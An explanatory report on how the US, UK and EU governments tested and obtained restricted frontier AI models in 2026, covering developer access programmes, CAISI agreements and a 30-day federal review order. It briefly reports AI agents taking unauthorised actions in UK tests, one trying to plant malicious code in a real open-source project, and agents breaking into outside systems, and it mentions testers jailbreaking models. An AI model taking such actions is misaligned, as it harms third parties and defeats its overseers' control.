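# Government access to unreleased frontier AI models: how agencies evaluate and procure models that developers have restricted

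## Restricted models and the agencies that want them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model close to the limit of what any developer can build at the time. It can write software, reason through long problems, operate a computer and help with research, and its developer usually sells it to anyone who opens an account. In 2026, however, the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI each finished models that they gave only to chosen organisations, mainly because the models had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Finished models released this way are called restricted models. Governments want them both to test how dangerous they are and to use them, most often on flaws in the governments' own systems.

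"Unreleased" is a broader term that covers any model the public cannot use, including one available only to its developer's staff. Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model behind most of the events of 2026, was at first available only to staff. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, the company gave its staff access to an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review meant to rule out damage to internal systems. On 7 April it publicly announced the model and a short list of outsiders who could use it. Many of them had already had access for several weeks.

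A restricted model often differs from a public one in its safeguards, the refusals, filters and account checks that keep a model from helping with harmful requests. For example, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, are the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with filters that catch some high-risk requests about hacking and biology and pass them to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to organisations that already had Mythos Preview, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

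In late November, Anthropic was still offering a public model, Fable 5.2, and a restricted one, Mythos 5.2, for vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the public model scored 74.6% on a benchmark of scientific tasks and the restricted one 75.3%, a gap the company attributes to tasks where the safeguards intervene. For most work, then, the public model performs nearly as well. The restriction matters for a few subjects, which are the ones a security agency cares about.

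### Why a developer holds back a finished model

Anthropic gave its main reason on the day of the announcement. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and the company wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at this work. To use a vulnerability, an attacker must turn it into a working exploit and usually has to combine several exploits to reach anything valuable. Anthropic's testers were most worried that Mythos Preview could also do these later steps and assemble a complete chain of exploits, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*.

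The same skill helps defenders repair flaws, so a general release would have given it to attackers and defenders at the same time, and defenders are slower to act. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the bottleneck had moved from discovering flaws to verifying them, reporting them and releasing patches. A limited release gives defenders a head start on this work. The head start is temporary, because Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

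Anthropic's other reason was that it had no safeguards good enough for a wider release. It planned to try new ones on a less dangerous model first, and on 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built what was needed. One week later it released Fable 5. The release is more consistent with that statement than it seems. Anthropic had said it was difficult to make safeguards both strong and precise, since much legitimate security work looks like an attack, and Fable 5 gave up some of the precision. Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that the company was being deliberately conservative and that the filters would block some legitimate security work. The strength of the filters came into dispute within days, when the US government restricted both models over fears that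 users could get around the filters.

No rule forced Anthropic's April decision. A footnote in the system card states that the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own written commitments about dangerous capabilities. The system card also rates the model's overall risk of catastrophe as low. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) reports that the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on developing or deploying AI in October 2026. So the company was exercising its own judgement about cyberattacks, which it could revise at any time.

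Axios pointed to a possible commercial motive for selective access. It lets a developer charge for hacking tools while keeping them out of the wrong hands, and both companies were then considering a stock-market listing. Anthropic set the price of Mythos Preview, once free credits ran out, at $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input and $125 per million of output. Caution and commercial interest would both lead to much the same release here, so the pattern of access alone doesn't show which weighed more.

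### How restricted release works

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving Mythos to organisations it selects, for use in cyber defence. The announcement named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentioned more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. These are the "roughly 50" initial partners cited in later statements. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 more, in over 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. The new members included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. For most of them, Anthropic's test was whether a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. Anthropic declined to name them, as Bloomberg Government noted in *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access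 to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

Members use the model through Anthropic's own service or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, without receiving a copy of it. The terms limited Mythos Preview to cybersecurity. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to look for misuse. Such an arrangement is ordinary for a bank but harder to accept for an agency with sensitive networks.

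Later in the year Anthropic began giving more defenders the model's results without access to the model itself. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (21 August 2026), Anthropic argued that the greatest risk comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user try to steer the model. A customer whose security product runs Mythos in the background gets a list of suggested patches and cannot ask for an exploit. On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a Cyber Verification Program, in which security teams apply for one of three levels of access, and moved existing members to the Specialized Access level.

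OpenAI's comparable programme is Daybreak. It grew out of Trusted Access for Cyber, through which OpenAI was already preparing a limited release of a Mythos-like model when Mythos Preview appeared, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak* (Turner, 2026) dates Daybreak's launch to 12 May. CyberScoop described three levels at launch: the standard GPT-5.5 for general business use, the same model with trusted access for vetted security staff, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work under closer control.

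In August OpenAI split its offer to security partners into Daybreak Blue, for a broad range of defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for jobs such as penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to attack its systems. Some partners also got a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, that is "less likely to refuse higher-risk tasks", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. Companies apply and OpenAI reviews them. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), approved partners such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike use the models on their customers' behalf, but the customers don't get access themselves. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access and support over six months, as Mboizi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands*.

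At first, the developers alone decided who could join either programme. By the end of June, the US government also helped decide. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6, its next general model, only to partners the government had approved, and that Anthropic needed federal clearance before it could restore Mythos 5 to a small group.

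### Testing a model and using it

Officials may mean either of two things by "access" to a restricted model. One is evaluation access, which lets a government body test a model but not use it in its own work. Before the April announcement, for example, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside testers, including government organisations, who examined it for risks such as cyberattack, loss of human control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic used their results in its own risk assessment.

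Operational access is permission for an agency to use the model for its own purposes. The US Treasury wanted to use Mythos to find flaws in its own software, according to The Straits Times' *US government works to give agencies use of Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI*.

Testers use a model to learn about the model itself, whereas the Treasury would have used it to learn about its own systems. Most of the practical differences between testing and operational use follow from that. Testers want to see everything the model can do, so they may ask for a reduced-safeguard version, a copy with some or all of its safeguards removed. (Anthropic produces such a copy of its models during training and calls it "helpful only".) Testers can often work on practice targets, but an agency using the model operationally has to give it code from real systems, so it needs a contract, a security approval and some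 agreement on what the developer may keep and what it may forbid. Officials also wanted agencies to have less than the full model, and in April the White House was discussing a "modified version".

An agency with one kind of access does not necessarily have the other. Anthropic briefed senior officials across the government on Mythos's abilities before its limited release, but a briefing is neither kind of access. Two months after the announcement, agency technology chiefs still had no clear direction from the White House on how to get Mythos or what to do with it, according to *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026).

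### Who does what in the US government

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, writes rules that bind federal agencies. The federal chief information officer works at OMB and leads on information technology. Gregory Barbaccia, who held the post in April, wrote the email telling Cabinet departments that OMB was preparing protections for the use of Mythos. The National Cyber Director, whose office Congress created in 2021, advises the president on cybersecurity and coordinates policy between agencies. Sean Cairncross helped lead the response to Mythos as director until November, when the White House replaced him with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as acting director. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* covers his part in both that response and the June executive order.

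CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, helps defend civilian agencies and critical infrastructure. It publishes warnings, responds to break-ins and issues directives on matters such as patching. Its division of work with OMB is clearest in security logging, where OMB set new requirements for agencies in May and CISA followed in August with a technical design for meeting them, according to FedScoop's *Shared cyber services turn recent OMB memo into cyber advantage*. CISA obtained full access to Mythos Preview in about the second week of June, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

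The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, the NSA's director also decides which models pass a classified threshold of cyber ability. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says the order set up a voluntary government review of the most capable models and told agencies to prioritise defending military, national security and civilian systems. The NSA also uses such models, though parts of it lost access to Mythos 5 later in June, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*.

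The NSA is part of the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The department signs its own AI contracts, and in March it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on military use. On the civilian side, the General Services Administration negotiates contracts that many agencies can buy from. It also runs FedRAMP, the programme that checks the security of cloud services.

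Two more bodies are part of the Commerce Department. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models and is usually the body with evaluation access. The Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls, which the government used to restrict Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June.

Some of these names changed during the year. On 29 September, the president ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allows. The same day, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the order and the accord. CAISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the NSA now has a Super Intelligence Security Center, as ExecutiveGov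 reported.

Although the renaming was public, outsiders still could not read the administration's working framework for frontier models in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed among the resulting unknowns which models the framework covers and whether developers may share them with other governments. The accord has moved faster. On 3 December, officials and the signatories set dates for its first controls, including an outside auditor for each company by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

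### 2026 in dates

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic opens an early Mythos Preview to its own staff | Anthropic |
| March | The Department of War declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Wingrove and Metz |
| March | A court blocks a ban on government use of Anthropic's technology | The Straits Times |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing | Anthropic |
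| 14 April | The federal chief information officer emails departments about Mythos | The Straits Times |
| 12 May | OpenAI launches Daybreak | Turner |
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | White House |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations to Glasswing | Anthropic |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to existing Mythos users | Axios |
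| About 10 June | CISA gets full access to Mythos Preview | DiMolfetta |
| Mid-June | The government bars foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5; Anthropic switches both off worldwide | Wingrove and Metz |
| By 24 June | Parts of the NSA lose Mythos 5 | DiMolfetta |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department clears Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners | Wingrove and Metz |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits its GPT-5.6 preview to government-approved partners | Wingrove and Metz |
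| 10 August | OpenAI expands its Daybreak partner programme | OpenAI |
| 21 August | Anthropic starts offering Mythos 5 inside security products | Anthropic |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Crowell & Moring |
| 4 October | The president announces a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy | Crowell & Moring |
| 6 October | Anthropic moves Glasswing members into its three-level verification programme | Anthropic |
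| 19 November | The White House replaces the National Cyber Director | Hindustan Times |
| 3 December | Officials and the accord's signatories set dates for the first controls | CNA |

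## Agreements that let government testers in early

In the United States, the Commerce Department's testing body cannot require developers to share unreleased models, so it signs a voluntary agreement with each company willing to do so.

### From two memoranda to five companies

The practice began on 29 August 2024, when CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the companies would give the institute access to their major new models before and after public release. Both sides would study how to evaluate and reduce risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely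 with its British counterpart. Memoranda of this kind are not legally binding (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so a company could stop sharing its models without breaking any law.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Anthropic and OpenAI later renegotiated their memoranda, on a date that is not public, to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. By May 2026 both partnerships were "ongoing and reflect[ed] updated MOUs", according to a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Anthropic's partnership therefore continued while the company was fighting the Pentagon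 in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk and the president wanted agencies to phase out its products.

On 5 May 2026, four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, CAISI announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In 2024 NIST had described the purpose of such agreements in terms of safety risks and ways to mitigate them. In *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it wrote instead about national security, testing in classified settings and "the state of international AI competition", and did not mention the British institute. The link with Britain had not ended, though. In March, in slides for an advisory committee, NIST (2026) had listed the UK institute among the partners with which CAISI had a memorandum.

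CAISI had no firmer legal basis than its agreements did. Congress had not written it into law by May, although some lawmakers had introduced bills to do so, according to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal. One commerce secretary had already renamed and redirected it, and another could do the same.

### What happens under an agreement

An evaluation starts when the developer gives CAISI access to a model before release, after release or both. NIST does not specify whether testers get a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or reach it through the developer's servers, but it says developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced safeguards. Testers need these versions to learn what an attacker could do after stealing the model or getting around its refusals, because asking an ordinary model to plan a break-in mostly measures how reliably it refuses.

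Testers also try to trick models into getting around their own refusals and other safeguards, which is called jailbreaking. Developers' terms of service normally forbid this, so NIST's March slides list a waiver of those terms among the things a memorandum provides, along with "privileged access" to models and confidential sharing of results.

CAISI tests models with specialists from other agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which its predecessor set up in November 2024 and CAISI now chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members: the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department (including ten national laboratories), Homeland Security (including CISA), and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

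The taskforce exists because the knowledge needed to judge some answers is spread across the government. A software engineer can check whether an exploit works, but the people who can tell whether advice on a nuclear weapon is correct mostly work in the Energy Department's laboratories. Members develop tests together, conduct joint risk assessments and do red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. According to NIST's *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT or Committee) Minutes* (2026), NIST provides the infrastructure, and agencies such as the NSA, Homeland Security and Energy use it to probe models for the vulnerabilities that concern them.

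A developer that signs with a civilian measurement agency may also be letting in the intelligence and defence agencies. The May announcement states that evaluators "from across government" may take part. According to the March slides, one of the taskforce's goals is to pass its findings to the national security community "for use in their mission space". This is still evaluation access, but a finding such as "this model can reliably break into that kind of system" is useful to an intelligence agency for purposes beyond safety, and nothing public limits what the agency does with it.

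The 2026 agreements support testing in classified environments, which evaluators need when the questions or correct answers are secret. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested" in such environments, but NIST wrote only that the agreements make this possible. CAISI's formal role is to lead the unclassified evaluations, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still stated after the center's name changed. Executive Order 14409 assigned the classified cyber benchmark to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA.

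After the tests, CAISI shares the results with the developer in confidence to help it improve its safeguards. CAISI also uses the results to improve its own methods. To support this work, it has separate agreements with research organisations such as METR, RAND and SecureBio, which give it access to private benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and let it share the versions it has improved.

### What the public gets to see

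By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. The centre's page gives no newer figure. The total is hard to interpret because the May announcement does not break it down by developer or by whether testing came before or after release. The announcement does show that pre-deployment evaluation was routine well before Executive Order 14409.

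CAISI gives American developers their results privately, and most of what it published was about China. The AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models "as appropriate", and it published one of DeepSeek's models that compared them with American ones and described their security flaws.

In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports of its model reviews while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. On 30 June, Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let publication resume "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help American developers and the researchers who build benchmarks (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*,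 2026). The centre did post an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. But in November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* still reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had started asking why in August.

### What the public texts leave out

The government announced these agreements but did not publish them. Outsiders know the terms from press releases and a few slides, which omit several details that would determine how useful an evaluation is.

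Neither announcement sets a minimum period between giving testers a model and releasing it to the public. A team can build tests for a new ability in three months, but in four days it can only rerun old ones. The announcements also don't require developers to submit the version they will release, so a company could keep training a model after testers have finished evaluating it.

The public texts of these agreements contain no rule on how long the government may keep the material testers accumulate, which agencies may hold it, or whether the developer can ask for it back. A collection of jailbreaks that still work is dangerous in itself, and testers may also hold prompts, outputs, working exploits, and possibly a copy of the model.

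The largest gap in the agreements is how they handle a bad result. If CAISI found that an unreleased model gave real help to someone building a biological weapon, the public texts would let it inform the developer and other agencies. But they don't set a threshold for failing, let CAISI delay the release, or require the developer to fix anything. NIST calls such fixes "voluntary product improvements". When the government stopped a model in June 2026, it used export controls, which apply whether or not a company has agreed to testing.

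Defenders of the arrangement could reply that companies take part because of this flexibility, and that a developer warned of a serious danger has strong reasons to act, including its potential liability. This is plausible when the danger would hurt the developer's own business, but less convincing when the fix is expensive and the harm would fall on others. Because the results are confidential, outsiders can't check how developers have behaved in such cases.

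### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government created its institute in 2023 without an act of Parliament, and the institute relies on voluntary cooperation, as CAISI does. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and shifted its emphasis toward crime and national security and away from the effects of AI on society, Fortune (2025) reported. The same day, the government announced that it would explore using Anthropic's models in public services, so a company whose models the institute tested was also a potential government supplier.

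For some time the institute had deeper access than the public American texts describe. In September 2025 Anthropic stated that government researchers had received systems at several stages of development, non-public configurations and internal security information, and that their findings had changed its defences. Ticong (2026) explains in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that a tester who gets a model only after launch can still find problems, but too late for the developer to fix safeguards before anyone uses the model.

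The AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and published its results, which CAISI was not doing for American models. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found the model a step up from earlier frontier models. According to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, publicly called it the "most capable model we've ever evaluated for cyber", and the Bank of England and the Treasury planned to meet about the threat to finance. The Decoder reported that the institute also tested a newer version in May.

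The NSA's British counterparts said they also had access to Mythos through the institute, according to Axios' *Scoop* on the NSA's own use of the model. It is unclear whether those agencies only tested it or also used it for their own work. If they did use it, an agreement meant for evaluation gave Britain a form of operational access that American agencies were still trying to arrange through the White House.

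In April, UK officials were preparing to give leading banks vetted access to Claude Mythos within weeks, so that they could try the model in isolated settings, according to Crowdfund Insider's *UK Government in Discussions with Anthropic for Limited Access to Claude Mythos* (2026). On 29 May the banks still had no access. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said that Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis but that access had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the US administration", as quoted in Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*.

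On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved American organisations only, without first submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, noted that this was the first time the company had bypassed the British testers. The Cabinet Office replied that cooperation with Anthropic continued, and that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

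Anthropic did not explain the decision, but it may have hesitated to send the next model because of incidents in the institute's earlier tests. Some weeks before, the institute had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents across 122 test runs, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. The institute had given the agents internet access and turned off the developer's cyber safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged failures in security controls as well as in the model's behaviour, and paused some external cyber evaluations.

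Pressure from Washington is the likelier explanation. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, summarizing a Financial Times report, said some officials in Whitehall suspected that the US administration had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, though nobody had confirmed it. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. On 25 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the White House had asked both companies to let American testers go before British ones, and that Anthropic had now declined to submit a second model within a month. Worry about the institute's test environment would not explain OpenAI's case, since OpenAI had shared its model with the institute a few weeks earlier.

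The Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment in August of how losing access to the newest models would affect the country. The institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press. It could buy staff and equipment with that money, but the models belong to companies subject to another government's authority.

### The European Union

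Unlike the British and American testers, the European Commission has the legal power to evaluate general-purpose AI models and request access to them, including to their source code, under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act. Under the Act's original timetable, the article applied from 2 August 2026. But the Act regulates models placed on the EU market, and a developer that gives a model only to American organisations can argue that it has not placed the model there. The power is therefore weaker for restricted models than for those Europeans can already use.

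When the US government barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, the Commission objected that security was a "common problem" and that measures should not discriminate against partners. Anthropic's models returned to the world market some weeks later. Mythos 5.1 then launched only to vetted American organisations, which excluded European bodies and the British institute.

### Why developers sign, and what critics fear

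Developers benefit from these agreements because government specialists look for faults in subjects where a private company has little expertise and may not legally hold the relevant secrets. The specialists report those faults privately, while there is time to fix them. Developers also get a single point of contact in a government with many agencies interested in AI. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed the May agreements, saying evaluation should be led "at the federal level". Companies that fear a different testing rule in every state have an interest in federal leadership.

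Concern for their reputation can also lead developers to accept outside testing. By August OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the centre more money and support. In November it opened its laboratories to four private evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said public reports from independent assessors help people see more clearly how developers manage risk, and it linked the work to its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The company was under pressure after its agents had broken into outside systems, and California sued it the same week.

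Those private evaluators may see more than CAISI does. Depending on the task, OpenAI gives them model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the staff responsible. NIST's public texts contain no promise of such detailed access for government testers. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord requires neither a government auditor nor a common test method. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies are encouraged to hire their own evaluators.

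Critics worry most that testers who need a developer's permission will be careful not to offend it. The developer chooses what to share and can stop sharing, so a tester that writes a harsh report could lose access to the next model. Staff also move between developers and testers. Collin Burns, whom the administration chose in April as director of CAISI, came from Anthropic and reportedly lasted four days before officials pushed him out.

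The White House, however, was responsible for much of what the testers lost in 2026. Administration officials halted CAISI's public reports, and the reported request to put American testers first also came from the White House. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and in November the centre still had no permanent head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the centre will soften its findings to suit the industry or the president. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it prominence and a larger budget than its present $10 million a year.

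In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommended putting federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, between developers and the deciding agencies to check the standards that agencies apply to frontier models. These centres already have secure facilities, and they don't depend on developers' money because their contracts restrict outside work. They would still depend on developers agreeing to hand over models for assessment.

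## The 30-day review of the most capable models

Under CAISI's agreements, government testers see whichever models a developer chooses to share. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 added a second way for the government to get models for evaluation, led by national security agencies and meant for models that are unusually good at hacking. Developers may still refuse to hand over a model, but they have no say in whether the government classes it as one of the most capable.

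Earlier versions of the order were stricter. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made vetting compulsory. The version the president was due to sign in May gave the government 90 days with each model. He rejected it hours before the ceremony and told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), his adviser David Sacks, who had reportedly led the opposition, called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying their releases.

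### What the order sets up

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can attack computer systems. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The benchmark measures only cyber ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but gave real help to someone making a biological weapon would fall outside the order, whatever CAISI's testers thought of it.

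The director of the NSA makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Department of War. The sentence that gives the director this power follows one about setting the threshold, so it isn't quite clear whether the director sets the threshold, applies it to each model, or does both. The Federation of American Scientists reads it as giving the director both jobs, and objects that when one agency writes the standard and judges models against it, nobody outside can catch its mistakes. Agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The order creates no right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that thought the NSA had misjudged its model could not appeal under the order.

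Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, objected on the day of signing, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The label itself imposes no duty, so a developer whose model gets it can refuse access and launch on schedule. But the law firm Ropes & Gray warned that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become a standard of care, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure. It added that submitting a model to an American signals intelligence agency may be awkward for foreign developers in their home countries.

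The order describes a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask the government, while a model is still in development, whether it counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The developer and the government then together choose the trusted partners that may use the model before its wider release.

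The order counts the 30 days back from the date on which developers plan to release the model "to other trusted partners", a phrase that also makes the government a trusted partner. Many accounts get this timing wrong. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), for example, counts the days back from the model's public release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out the difference, and notes that 30 days is a maximum and that the government gets no veto at the end.

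Suppose a developer plans to give a model to fifty companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 December. Under the order, the government could have it throughout September, before any of the companies. If the 30 days were counted back from public release, the government would get it in November, after the companies had used it for a month. A review period tied to public release would never have started for Mythos Preview, a restricted model that never went on general release, even though it is the kind of model that prompted the order.

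Choosing partners jointly gave the government a formal say in who gets early access, and it soon had a say in practice over GPT-5.6. The order states the purpose, to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but gives no criteria for choosing partners. Early access to a strong model is commercially valuable, and companies left out cannot appeal to any published criteria. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned in comments quoted by Tom's Hardware of possible "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

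Section 3(c) makes the scheme voluntary. It provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't cite section 3 as their authority to stop a release, but section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Mythos 5 and Fable 5. When it lifted the restrictions at the end of June, it kept the right to reconsider, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model therefore knows that the government can also act without its consent.

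Section 2(c) of the order deals separately with operational access. It gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance that, among other things, help agencies obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The help also extends to state and local authorities and to operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The NSA's label therefore marks a model as both dangerous enough to test early and one that CISA should help defenders get. But CISA's binding directives apply to federal civilian agencies and not to developers, so CISA can tell an agency to improve its defences but can't make Anthropic or OpenAI supply it with a model.

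Section 2(d) directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the many defenders who would get such models at once. The clearinghouse was meant to keep them from all scanning the same software, confirm the flaws they find, and decide which to patch first.

### The framework finished in August

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been completed by its deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and that the administration said it was talking to "many more" companies about what came next. The administration would not disclose the framework's contents or say when companies would start using it.

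The next day the White House held a staff-level meeting with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies, according to press accounts. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists the same six large companies as taking part in the process. The accounts differ on how settled the framework was. Forlini's sources described a review of the current draft, while Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the companies present had agreed to the arrangement. Attending a briefing is a smaller commitment than handing over a model, and no public list shows which of the companies have promised to hand one over.

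Outsiders have learned about the framework's contents from people who were briefed on it. According to Nolan, it covers models that are closed-source, state of the art and a risk to national security, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined the last two terms. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites Politico's sources as saying the vetting would focus on American developers' top products and exempt cheaper ones.

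Officials reportedly told companies to submit a model as close to launch-ready as possible, rather than an early checkpoint. The public texts of CAISI's agreements contain no such rule. Reviewing a model this late leaves its developer less time to fix any serious problem and gives it more reason to launch anyway. A mixture of administration officials would carry out the review, with no single agency in charge.

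Nolan also describes a rule requiring testers to keep submitted models in high-security environments and log access in detail. Another reported rule would limit employees' access to the model, which she takes to mean that a company's own staff might have to stop using their model while the government examined it. That would be a much bigger demand than a test. The leaked wording is unclear, and the rule may instead be about government staff, since the order's requirement on insider risk concerns the model once the government has it.

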